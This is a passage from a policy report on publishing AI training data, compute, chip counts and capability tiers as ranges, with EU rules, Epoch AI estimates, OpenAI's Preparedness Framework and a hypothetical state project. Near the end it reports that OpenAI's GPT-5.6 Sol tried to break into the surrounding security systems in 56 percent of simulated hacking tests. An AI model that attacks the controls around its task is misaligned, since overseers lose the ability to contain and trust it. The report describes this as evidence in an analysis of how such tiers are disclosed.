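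These objections are mostly about sources, and they have become stronger since developers began to publish. In August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab found that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Meta referred readers to a page about its web crawlers, and Google wrote that it had crawled educational, government, legal and research sites, among others. Developers have so far given the public vague answers about sources as well as sizes, although the Commission had accepted vagueness only for sizes.

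It is less clear how much secrecy the total itself deserves, since some developers evidently don't mind revealing it. Bria AI wrote "up to 19.2 billion tokens" in its summary, and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI disclosed in a technical report about 15 trillion tokens of text and images for its Kimi K2.5 model.

A company with a secret model has a better reason to object. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Suppose a rival estimates from a developer's chips that training took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If the rival also knows that the developer used 20 trillion tokens, it can work out that the model uses about 300 billion parameters at a time. If it knows only that the developer used more than 10 trillion tokens, it can only put the number below 600 billion. This is the mosaic argument applied to competitors instead of spies. It supports some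 blurring, but ranges that double at each step would still leave the rival with a wide margin of error.

The AI Office can judge the answers much better than the public can. It can check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, ask for the number of tokens to two significant figures, and compare that number with the published range. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to seek fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On August 29 it sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary and had not taken part in informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

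### Models for military and national security use

Article 2 of the AI Act excludes AI systems that an organisation, public or private, supplies or uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that builds a targeting system only for an army is therefore exempt, as the army would be if it built the system itself.

The exemption covers AI systems, meaning finished products, but the duties to report sizes apply to the models inside them. This distinction may not matter much for a state AI project, because those duties begin only when somebody puts a model on the EU market. A government that trained a model for its own intelligence service and never offered it to anyone else would not have to publish a summary, even without the exemption. California's law on training data, which also lets developers report dataset sizes in ranges, has a comparable exemption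 for national security systems that are available only to federal bodies, according to Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect*.

A project that shared a model with a commercial developer would be only partly hidden. Suppose a company sold a model to the public and a defence ministry then trained a copy further on classified data. The company would have to publish a summary of the public version's training data, so outsiders would know the size range of that data but not how much the ministry had added. If the ministry took over the model before the company released it, outsiders wouldn't know the original range either.

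A government could still use the European ranges voluntarily, but this would reveal very little. A frontier project would probably report more than 10 trillion tokens, as the leading companies do, and could give the same answer even if it used ten times as much data. Outsiders also could not easily detect a secret project from a missing summary. A summary might be missing because the government had taken over the company's model, but dozens are already missing, so lateness would be the more likely explanation.

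## Training compute and chip counts in orders of magnitude

Outsiders would learn more about a state AI project from its training compute and chip counts than from the European ranges for training data, because compute and chip counts vary more from one developer to another. The public and foreign governments would both want these figures because they show how large the effort is.

### What the public can learn now

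Laws mostly use training compute as a threshold. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if training it took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Above 10^25 FLOP, EU law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and the developer must evaluate it, report serious incidents and protect it against hackers. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

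Knowing that a model is above one of these thresholds gives a minimum for its compute but no maximum. A model's systemic-risk status doesn't reliably give even the minimum, because the Commission can designate models below 10^25 FLOP on other grounds.

The lines also become less informative as models grow. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that estimates how much compute developers use, identified xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10^26 FLOP. Extrapolating from past growth, Epoch projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

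Most leading developers don't publish their training compute. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on nine questions about compute, such as how many operations the final training run took and what hardware the company used. The average score was 26 percent. Only IBM and the business software company Writer disclosed the compute for their final run, and both scored 100 percent. OpenAI and Anthropic scored zero, and Google got one point out of nine. The developers thought to use the most compute were the most secretive about it. AI21 Labs, a smaller Israeli company, disclosed 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025.

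IBM's perfect score shows that a company can answer all nine questions, but IBM had less to lose by answering. Its model was small and cost about $10 million, so a rival would learn little about frontier models from its compute figure.

Outsiders can estimate some of the missing figures from the chips a developer used, or from the model's size and the amount of training data. When it has neither, Epoch AI compares the model's test scores with those of models whose compute is known. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known figures, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model, was 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, one power-of-ten band above the true figure of 7.9 × 10^24.

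Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP dates from mid-2025, so it has no figures for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Those models had the three highest scores on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities in September 2026, according to its *Data Insights*. Some older models on the list, including OpenAI's o1 and o3, also have no figure, because Epoch doesn't trust the test-score method for models that do extra computation while answering. As of September 2026, the largest training run Epoch knew of was still that of Grok 4, a 2025 model, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A developer may well have done a larger run since then that outsiders can't estimate.

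### A registry for officials

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that national governments keep a register of frontier models. Developers would have to report each model's size, the compute used to train and later improve it, its training data, the hardware and any test results. They would confirm or update the entry twice a year, and the government could fine those that failed to comply.

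The proposal does not include public bands. The registry would be confidential, so only officials would get the figures. The registry is also designed for companies, which would register a model before deploying it publicly, so it would not cover a model that a state project did not release.

A government could still use the same list of contents and require a state project to file such an entry with an independent office, which could then publish a band based on the exact figure. The EU's confidential documentation form already asks developers to tell national authorities their training compute only to the nearest order of magnitude, so at least one regulator has considered that precise enough for some official purposes.

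### How power-of-ten bands would sort real models

The table sorts five models by Epoch's estimates. A half-decade band is half as wide as an order-of-magnitude band on a logarithmic scale, so its top is about 3.2 times its bottom. ("Decade" here means a factor of ten, not ten years.)

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Order-of-magnitude band | Half-decade band |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 10^25–10^26 | 1–3.2 × 10^25 |
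| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 10^25–10^26 | 3.2–10 × 10^25 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 10^26–10^27 | 1–3.2 × 10^26 |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 10^26–10^27 | 3.2–10 × 10^26 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 10^26–10^27 | 3.2–10 × 10^26 |

Order-of-magnitude bands show large differences in training compute but can hide smaller ones. Grok 3 used about 22 times as much compute as GPT-4 and is one band higher. Grok 3 and Grok 4 share a band, which is reasonable because their estimates are less than 10 percent apart. Claude Opus 4 is also in that band, even though Grok 3 used three times as much compute.

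Order-of-magnitude bands are about as wide as an outside estimate made with poor information. Epoch AI estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was trained with between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, based on Anthropic's hint that training cost a few tens of millions of dollars. If Anthropic had then published an order-of-magnitude band, readers would have been more confident in the range but could hardly have narrowed it.

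For other models, a reported band would resolve uncertainty about the order of magnitude. Epoch thought that Claude Opus 4 probably took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, a range that crosses the boundary at 10^26. Its figures for GPT-4.5 conflict. The list gives 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, based on test scores. But in a footnote to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch guesses that training GPT-4.5 cost slightly less than the roughly $500 million spent on Grok 4. If OpenAI and xAI paid similar prices for each operation, GPT-4.5 would have used well over 10^26 FLOP, which would put it one band higher.

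Outsiders would have less evidence about a state project than about any of these companies. They couldn't test its model, so the test-score method wouldn't work, and its executives wouldn't hint at costs on podcasts. The public would therefore learn more from a band for a secret project than from one for a commercial project. So would a rival government, unless it already had a spy inside.

### What yearly reports would show

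Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a likely range of fourfold to sixfold. A project that kept pace would move up one order-of-magnitude band about every 17 months (log 10 / log 5 ≈ 1.43 years), or about every 20 months at fourfold growth and every 15 at sixfold.

If such a project reported once a year, about three reports in ten would show the same band as the year before, even though its compute had grown fivefold. The main weakness of order-of-magnitude bands is that readers couldn't tell those years from years in which the project had made no progress.

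Bands half an order of magnitude wide largely fix this problem. Each band spans a factor of only 3.2, so fivefold growth always moves a project across at least one boundary. If the band doesn't change for a year, readers know that the project grew more slowly than the industry usually does.

A rival government would also learn that the project had stalled. It might respond by slowing down and spending more on safety, or by hurrying to take the lead. The public in the project's own country has a strong interest in knowing about a stall because it is paying for the project. Any band narrow enough to reveal a stall to taxpayers also reveals it to foreigners, although delaying publication makes the information less useful for planning.

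Half-decade bands also let readers guess more accurately. A reader who picks the middle of the band on a logarithmic scale will be wrong by at most a factor of 1.8, compared with 3.2 for an order-of-magnitude band. That maximum error is smaller than the average error of Epoch's test-score method, which is a factor of 2.2 even when the model is public.

A rival with a good idea of a project's growth rate can learn more from a series of wide bands than from any one of them. Suppose the project's four yearly reports are 10^25–10^26, 10^26–10^27, 10^26–10^27 and 10^27–10^28 FLOP. If its compute grew exactly fivefold each year, the first figure must have been at least 2 × 10^25, or the second would not have reached 10^26. It must also have been below 4 × 10^25, or the third would have passed 10^27. The rival has narrowed the first figure from a factor of ten to a factor of two. Three years of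 growth multiply it by 125, so the latest figure is between 2.5 × 10^27 and 5 × 10^27.

In practice he wouldn't know the growth rate so precisely. If the project grew between fourfold and sixfold each year, the first figure could be anywhere from 1.7 to 6.2 × 10^25. The figure would be even harder to estimate for a project that trains a large model only every two or three years.

The case for wide bands seems weaker for compute than for surveillance orders, because it isn't clear what harm a narrower range would do. A terrorist who learns that the FBI isn't watching a particular email service can switch to it the same day. A foreign government that learns a project used 4 × 10^26 FLOP, rather than just more than 10^26, can adjust its own budget, but that takes years and depends on many other things. Wide bands may still be justified if the figure would also reveal a site, a schedule or a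 supplier.

### Why more compute doesn't always mean a better model

Compute is easy to misread as a measure of ability, partly because it is hard to decide what to count. Developers run many experiments before the final training run that produces a finished model. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that final runs accounted for 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. The shares were 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, two Chinese developers that published their accounts before going public.

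A project that counted all its research could therefore fall one order-of-magnitude band higher than an identical project that counted only final runs. The gap in operations is probably somewhat smaller, because Denain and Wu measured spending, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do. But the band would be almost useless if a government didn't say whether it counted all research or only final runs.

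Under the European Commission's rules, developers of models that might pose a systemic risk should count all the compute that contributes to the model's abilities, including what they use to generate private artificial training data. If they generate 100 samples and keep only the best 10, they count the compute for all 100. They may leave out the compute for safety tests, failed experiments, and a "parent" model whose answers they use to train a smaller one (distillation).

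The exclusion for parent models could give a secret project a large loophole. The project could train a model with 10^27 FLOP, never deploy it, distil it into a smaller one with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and truthfully report only the second figure under these rules.

The Commission also accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 percent. A developer that estimates 8 × 10^25 FLOP may have used 1.04 × 10^26, so a model near a boundary could end up in either band even if the developer reports in good faith.

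Changes in training methods cause more serious trouble. Developers first train a language model on a huge amount of text (pre-training) and then improve it (post-training). Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software rewards good results. Epoch AI writes that until recently, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Epoch roughly estimates that new reinforcement learning techniques, which appeared around September 2024, let developers get the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute.

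Epoch thinks this is why OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 was better at coding, search and many other tasks. But OpenAI's research spending on compute was growing, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so it probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. A band covering only the final training run could have stayed the same or fallen while OpenAI's effort and the quality of its models rose.

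GPT-5 wasn't the only such case. In the two and a half years after GPT-4 came out, most of the best models used less than three times its compute, according to Epoch. Three times GPT-4's figure is 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so most of them would have fallen in the same order-of-magnitude band as GPT-4. Anyone relying on that band would have missed nearly all the progress of those years.

xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than had been used for any other model, but according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that it lacked its competitors' algorithmic improvements, which are better training methods that get more ability from each operation.

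Training compute also leaves out inference, the work of running a finished model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between inference and research in 2025. A state project might have no customers, but it could run thousands of copies of its model on codebreaking or weapons design without changing its training compute band.

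A compute band measures the resources behind a model. It can show that a project is much too small to compete at the frontier, or that it has used as much compute as the largest companies, but not which of two projects in the same band has the better model.

### Why a plain chip count fails

Officials can count chips as they count warheads, but one chip can be many times as fast as another. Summit, a US government supercomputer that opened in 2018, had 27,648 of Nvidia's V100 chips. In 2025, Colossus, xAI's data center in Memphis, had about 200,000 chips of the much newer H100 class, about seven times as many.

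Nvidia rates the V100 at up to 125 trillion operations a second for AI work and the H100 at 989 trillion. By these ratings, Summit's chips together equaled about 3,500 H100s, and Colossus was about 57 times as powerful as Summit.

| System | Chips | Band by count | H100-equivalents | Band in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit | 27,648 | 10,000–99,999 | About 3,500 | 1,000–9,999 |
| Colossus | About 200,000 | 100,000–999,999 | About 200,000 | 100,000–999,999 |

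The two systems are one band apart by count and two bands apart by performance. A project that replaced old chips with fewer, better ones could report a lower count while its computing power rose.

An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing speed equal to the speed of one H100. To convert a stock of chips, an official multiplies the number of each type by its peak speed, divides by the H100's peak speed, and adds up the results. She has to use the same number format throughout, because most AI chips are faster when they store numbers less precisely. For the H800, for example, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, Denain and Wu use a peak speed that is about 50 percent higher in an 8-bit format than in a 16-bit one.

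The unit still overstates the usefulness of some chips. The H800 has the same peak speed as the H100 in the 16-bit format, but it moves data to and from other chips more slowly, so it is less useful in large training runs. If a government had bought many such chips, its total would overstate its training capacity. The error is usually much smaller than a factor of ten, so it matters little in an order-of-magnitude band unless the total is near a boundary.

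### Chips owned, installed and assigned

A government also has to say whether its figure counts chips owned or chips used. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest, while Google and Meta own enormous numbers of chips but give only some of them to their frontier AI teams. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) therefore treats the capacity a developer uses as separate from the capacity it owns.

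Three totals are useful for a state project:

- Chips owned are all those the government has bought for AI work, including any still in storage.
- Chips installed are those connected and powered, so that somebody can use them now.
- Chips assigned are those reserved for the project, whether the government owns or rents them.

Suppose a defense ministry owns 250,000 H100-equivalents. It has installed only 120,000 because a power station is late, and has assigned 60,000 of those to the project. In order-of-magnitude bands, it would report 100,000–999,999 owned, 100,000–999,999 installed and 10,000–99,999 assigned. An official could quote the first band to impress foreign rivals, or the last to reassure a parliament worried about costs.

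### What rivals can see from above

A large data center is hard to hide because it needs land, cooling equipment and as much electricity as a city. Epoch AI tracks such sites using satellite images and permit records. It estimates that the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and the computing power of 700,000 H100s, or roughly 640 H100-equivalents per megawatt.

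For OpenAI, which disclosed 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, Epoch's estimate is about 920 H100-equivalents per megawatt. An analyst who saw a government site with 300 megawatts of capacity could use these two ratios to guess that it held between 190,000 and 275,000 H100-equivalents, which falls within the half-decade band of 100,000–319,999.

Epoch's estimates for the five largest American developers suggest how little a chip band would add for a company that outsiders study closely.

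| Developer | Estimated H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind fit inside the half-decade band of 1 million to 3.2 million, and the range for SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, fits inside 320,000 to 1 million. If Epoch AI is right, these three companies would tell their rivals almost nothing by publishing half-decade bands, while Anthropic and Meta would reveal whether they were above or below 1 million.

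Outsiders would find a state project harder to estimate. Epoch's estimates rely on financial filings and company disclosures about power use, and a classified program provides neither. Satellite images can show a building, but not whether its halls are half empty or whether its chips are used for AI, weather forecasts or nuclear weapons simulations.

The supply of chips can also be hard to determine. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with the smuggling of about $3 billion worth of chips, which a count of legal sales alone would miss.

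Large sites are visible from above, so a competent rival already has a rough count of the installed chips, while ordinary citizens don't. This is a good argument for publishing that count as a band. It is a weaker argument for publishing the number of chips assigned to the project, which nobody can see from above. But that number is more useful to the public, because it shows how much of an expensive site the project uses.

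A band can also correct an exaggerated fear. Global AI computing power equals about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. If a government reported that its project had 10,000–31,999 H100-equivalents, other countries would know that it had less than 0.2% of the total and was far behind the leading companies. This would work only if they believed the report, and a rival that suspected a secret breakthrough might not.

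### A sample disclosure

Suppose a government runs a project called Alder, and its parliament has fixed the following lines, units and bands in law. The table shows Alder's report for 2028, with the secret figures added for comparison. The government would not publish those figures.

| Line | Secret figure | Published band | Publication date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest final training run to date | 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP | 10^26–10^27 FLOP | January 1, 2030 |
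| All research compute during the year | 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP | 10^27–10^28 FLOP | January 1, 2030 |
| Chips installed on December 31 | 410,000 H100-equivalents | 320,000–999,999 | July 1, 2029 |
| Chips assigned to Alder, average for the year | 240,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000–319,999 | July 1, 2029 |

Each band includes its bottom edge but not its top, so a run of exactly 10^27 FLOP falls in the band that starts there. The two compute lines use order-of-magnitude bands and a one-year delay, because a rival has no good way to estimate them. The two chip lines use half-order-of-magnitude bands, with edges at 1 and 3.2 times each power of ten, and a six-month delay. The lowest band in each series covers everything from zero up to 10^25 FLOP or 10,000 H100-equivalents.

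The bands hide Alder's schedule fairly well. A rival with the exact figures could calculate that the training run took about 33 days, assuming Alder used all its assigned chips at 35 percent of their peak speed. The same assumptions applied to the bands give a range of 10 days to 11 months.

A reader could object that the first line doesn't track what Alder can do. If the project switched to better reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, it could produce a far more capable model with a smaller run, and the line would not change. Because the line gives the largest run to date, it also doesn't show whether Alder trained anything in 2028. This was deliberate, because yearly figures would reveal a pause to rivals, but it means taxpayers can't see one either. The line does close the distillation loophole, because training a large parent model counts as a run of its own.

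Publishing the line for all research compute is harder to defend on security grounds, because it would give a rival information he could hardly get any other way. If this total moved up a band while the largest run stayed in the same one, he could guess that Alder was running experiments to prepare for a much bigger model. The one-year delay helps, but it also makes the figure less useful at home. At fivefold yearly growth, Alder would use about 25 times as much research compute in 2030, when the 2028 figure was published, as it had in 2028, so the public would be debating an outdated picture of the project.

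Security officials would probably object most to the installed-chip figure, because a rival could use it to infer that a hidden site exists. Suppose a rival has found Alder's main site, which has 300 megawatts of power, and estimates that it holds at most 275,000 H100-equivalents. The report gives a total of at least 320,000. If the estimate is right, at least 45,000 are somewhere else, and the rival knows to look for a second site. A government with a hidden site could avoid this by reporting installed chips in order-of-magnitude bands. Alder's band would then be 100,000–999,999, and the main site alone could account for it.

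Alder's managers could manipulate the line for assigned chips more easily than the others. Assigning a chip only takes paperwork, so they could leave 200,000 chips with a weather agency for nine months, borrow them for one large training run and report a low average for the year. They could also rent capacity from a company and leave it out of the report. The law would have to define the average by hours of use and include rented chips. Even then, the ministry would decide whether an experiment belonged to Alder or to a related program.

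## Capability tiers as a form of range

Even if Alder reported its compute and chips honestly, readers would know little about what its models could do. To inform them, a government could publish a capability tier, as commercial developers already do. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI rated its GPT-6 Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity.

### How test results become one word

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two capability levels in each of three areas. It is the company's rulebook for models that could help kill thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

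| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making known weapons | Enables experts to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production process without human help |
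| Self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research |

A model that meets neither definition in an area has no named level there. GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released on February 5, 2026, shows how OpenAI gets from test results to a level. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), testers gave it three kinds of cybersecurity test:

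- In capture-the-flag challenges, the model had to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a program or machine. It made 16 attempts at each challenge.
- In CVE-Bench, it attacked web applications with real flaws, without seeing their source code. It made three attempts at each of 34 challenges.
- In Cyber Range, it had to carry out an attack with many steps on a simulated network.

OpenAI had set a pass mark for each of the three kinds of test. A model had to pass all three to count as High, but passing wasn't enough by itself, partly because the simulated networks had no defenders who might notice an attack. An internal committee weighs such results with other evidence, using what the framework calls "holistic judgment", and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. All these attempts are reduced to one of three outcomes: below High, High or Critical.

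Anyone who knows that a company received 499 letters can put that number in the right band, but two careful testers with identical results could choose different capability tiers because they disagree about whether a target was "reasonably hardened" or how many systems count as "many".

The steps between capability tiers have no common size. A training run of 10^27 FLOP is ten times as large as one of 10^26, but nobody can say how many times more capable a model in OpenAI's Critical tier is than one in its High tier. OpenAI's general rule is that High models make existing dangers significantly worse, while Critical models create a new kind of danger. A High rating in biology also has no fixed relation to a High rating in self-improvement.

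### Found, assumed or not ruled out

OpenAI made three different kinds of claim about its models' cybersecurity levels in 2026.

| Date | Model | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI treats it as High | It passed all three kinds of test, but OpenAI had no definitive evidence that it was High |
| August 7 | Astra | OpenAI can't rule out Critical | Preliminary tests and expert assessments |
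| September 1 | Astra | It meets the Critical threshold | Further tests, including working attacks on a well-defended browser and operating system |

"Cannot rule out" describes the evidence, and "treating as High" describes the company's response to it. In February, OpenAI couldn't rule out High, so it applied the label and the safeguards that go with it. In August, it couldn't rule out Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced stricter security and a pause in some internal work on Astra, but OpenAI did not apply the Critical label. The published levels alone don't show that OpenAI expressed its doubts in nearly the same words both times. A developer could also use "cannot rule out" whether it thought the chance was 5 percent or 60 percent.

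Readers can easily miss these distinctions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high'" in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). In its announcement that day, the company said it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks. Someone who read only Altman's post would have thought OpenAI had confirmed this capability, when it had assigned the rating as a precaution.

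The evidence in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) is much stronger. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, a browser component that runs JavaScript. During this test, Astra also found and used two unreported flaws. In separate expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the computer. It also gained full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user account.

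OpenAI measured these abilities, but it still had to judge whether they qualified as Critical. The definition requires attacks on "many" critical systems, and the published examples cover only a few. In its plain-language summary, OpenAI says Astra can work "without a person guiding each step", a looser condition than the framework's "without human intervention". Astra may well meet the full definition, perhaps through the alternative test of planning new kinds of attack, but readers can't confirm this from the examples.

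Finding that a model falls short of a level is less conclusive than finding that it reaches one. OpenAI treats the result of any one round of tests as a lower bound, because people may later find better ways to draw out a model's abilities. A tier's upper limit therefore depends on how hard the testers tried, unlike the firm upper limit of AT&T's 0–499 band.

The same caution applies to Anthropic's levels for chemical and biological weapons. Broadly, CB-1 concerns help with known weapons and CB-2 help with new ones. Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5.5 at CB-1 but not at CB-2. Readers can infer that Anthropic considered the model dangerous with known weapons but did not conclude the same about new ones. They can't tell how close the model came to CB-2. They also can't equate CB-1 and CB-2 with OpenAI's High and Critical levels, because OpenAI also counts a model as Critical if it can make certain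 known agents from start to finish without human help.

### What changes inside a tier

OpenAI kept the same cybersecurity label through a very large improvement, then changed it after a small one. GPT-5 scored 27 percent on capture-the-flag challenges in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent that November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI's system card for the later model called it "very capable" in cybersecurity but still below High.

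The next two models were GPT-5.2-Codex, also below High, and GPT-5.3-Codex, the first that OpenAI treated as High. They did equally well on the professional capture-the-flag challenges and scored 87 and 90 percent on CVE-Bench. With 102 attempts each, that is a difference of about three attempts, which could easily arise by chance between equally good models. OpenAI said that GPT-5.2-Codex had lacked the consistency required for High, which it uses CVE-Bench to measure. The committee also had Cyber Range results and other evidence, so those three attempts may not have decided the classification. Still, network defenders would have learned more from the jump to 76 percent than from the change of label.

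The Critical tier also has no upper limit. In October 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, which it also rated Critical. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that Terra matches Astra on a set of professional tasks at a tenth of the price per token, although Astra remains better at the most complex programming. For the same money, a user could therefore have Terra process ten times as much text, which is a large advantage when searching thousands of programs for flaws. Yet both models have the same label, as would a future model far better than either.

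A capability tier also leaves out how a model tends to behave. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it had rated High, some very hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment and left the surrounding security systems as a possible shortcut. Without its usual safeguards, the model tried to break into those systems in 56 percent of the tests. Readers could not have guessed this from the High rating, which describes what a model can do.

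### When a developer redefines a level

OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, so the same word can mean different things before and after that date. The table compares the revised version with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) only on the ability in each row.

| Ability | Level in 2023 | Level in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, but not in all software | High | Critical |
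| Enabling anyone, even without training, to make a known biological weapon | Critical | High |
| Writing something as persuasive as a typical newspaper opinion piece | Medium | None |

In the first row, OpenAI made Critical easier to reach. The 2023 definition required a model to exploit flaws "across all software projects", which hardly any test could establish. Under that wording, OpenAI's published attacks on a browser and an operating system would not have been enough. Astra could still have qualified by planning new kinds of attack, a criterion that appears in both versions. But someone who compared an old rating with a new one could mistake the change of wording for progress.

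The second row shows the opposite effect. Suppose a secret project's model improved from helping people with basic training to helping anyone. The 2023 rules would have required the project to report a move from High to Critical, but the 2025 rules would let it report High both times. OpenAI may have had good reasons for the change, but a government that wanted to hide such an improvement could redefine its tiers in the same way without publishing a false statement.

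The revision also removed the "low" and "medium" levels, which OpenAI said had played no practical part in its safety work. OpenAI stopped rating persuasion altogether, saying that the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm and that it would handle them under other policies. It announced both changes, but the public still lost a rating that had been rising. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) noted that recent models had already reached medium for persuasion.

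OpenAI also changed what it rated. In 2023, it planned to score each model before and after adding safeguards, and to release only models that scored medium or below with safeguards in place. The 2025 levels describe the model's ability itself. A model rated "medium" under the old system could therefore have been quite dangerous without its safeguards.

Developers often leave such changes out of their own accounts. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of AI developers' safety frameworks, commitment by commitment. Eight of the revisions came with an explanation from the developer, and together they contained 392 changes to what the developers had promised. For 64 percent of these changes, a reader could not have learned from the explanation what had changed and in which direction. For 30 percent, the explanation didn't even mention the general kind of commitment affected.

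OpenAI's 2025 revision was somewhat better than average, with 57 and 24 percent. Of the 42 changes Zhu counted, 30 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, only two strengthened one, and the rest were additions. As an example of a weakened commitment, OpenAI had promised in 2023 to keep enabling external research and government access, but in 2025 it kept only an optional provision for outside evaluation. Its twelve-item list of changes does not include this.

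The 30 percent figure is more reliable than the 64 percent figure. Language models did much of the coding, no second person coded the changes independently, and the coders often disagreed about whether an explanation had announced a change fully or only in part. They agreed much better on whether it had mentioned the change at all.

One of Google DeepMind's thresholds concerned models that substantially speed up AI research, "e.g. 2x" compared with the rates of 2020–2024. Zhu found that the company later removed this figure and compared progress with "historical rates" instead. Google DeepMind (2025) announced the change as having "sharpened" its definitions. Suppose a project's research had become three times as fast as in 2020–2024, with most of the gain coming early. The project would be over the old threshold, but under the new one it could choose a recent year as its baseline and argue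 that the latest increase wasn't substantial.

OpenAI's definitions may soon change again. In 2025, the company expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. It was still rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In late October, when two OpenAI models were at Critical, Help Net Security was still quoting the April 2025 definition. OpenAI also describes cyber risk in a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, so a published level should always come with the name and date of the document that defines it.

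A developer can prevent much of this confusion by reporting old and new results together. OpenAI did something similar in September 2026, when it updated some of its tests of Astra's behaviour. It added the results from the new versions to an appendix of Astra's system card and recorded the change in a dated log (OpenAI, 2026).

### A classified project that publishes only its tier

Suppose Alder's annual report for 2028 gives its cybersecurity level as Critical and contains nothing else about its models. The public could use this if the law attached duties to the level. For example, OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards during development once a model is Critical, and for a halt in development until the company has specified them. If parliament had made this rule law, its members would know to ask whether Alder had stopped and what had allowed it to resume.

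They could not decide whether the project was worth its cost. Alder's model might be no better than one that any business can rent, or it might be years ahead. They also could not tell whether the model had improved since the last report, because a project already at the top level can only report that level again.

A reported tier reveals more to rivals in some areas than in others. Since October 2026, OpenAI's paying subscribers have had access to a model rated Critical for cybersecurity, though with safeguards against misuse. A foreign government would therefore learn little from hearing that a large state project had one too. It would learn much more from a first Critical rating for self-improvement, which would mean that Alder might soon advance much faster, and it might hurry to keep up. The case for delaying or withholding a tier is therefore stronger for self-improvement than for cybersecurity.

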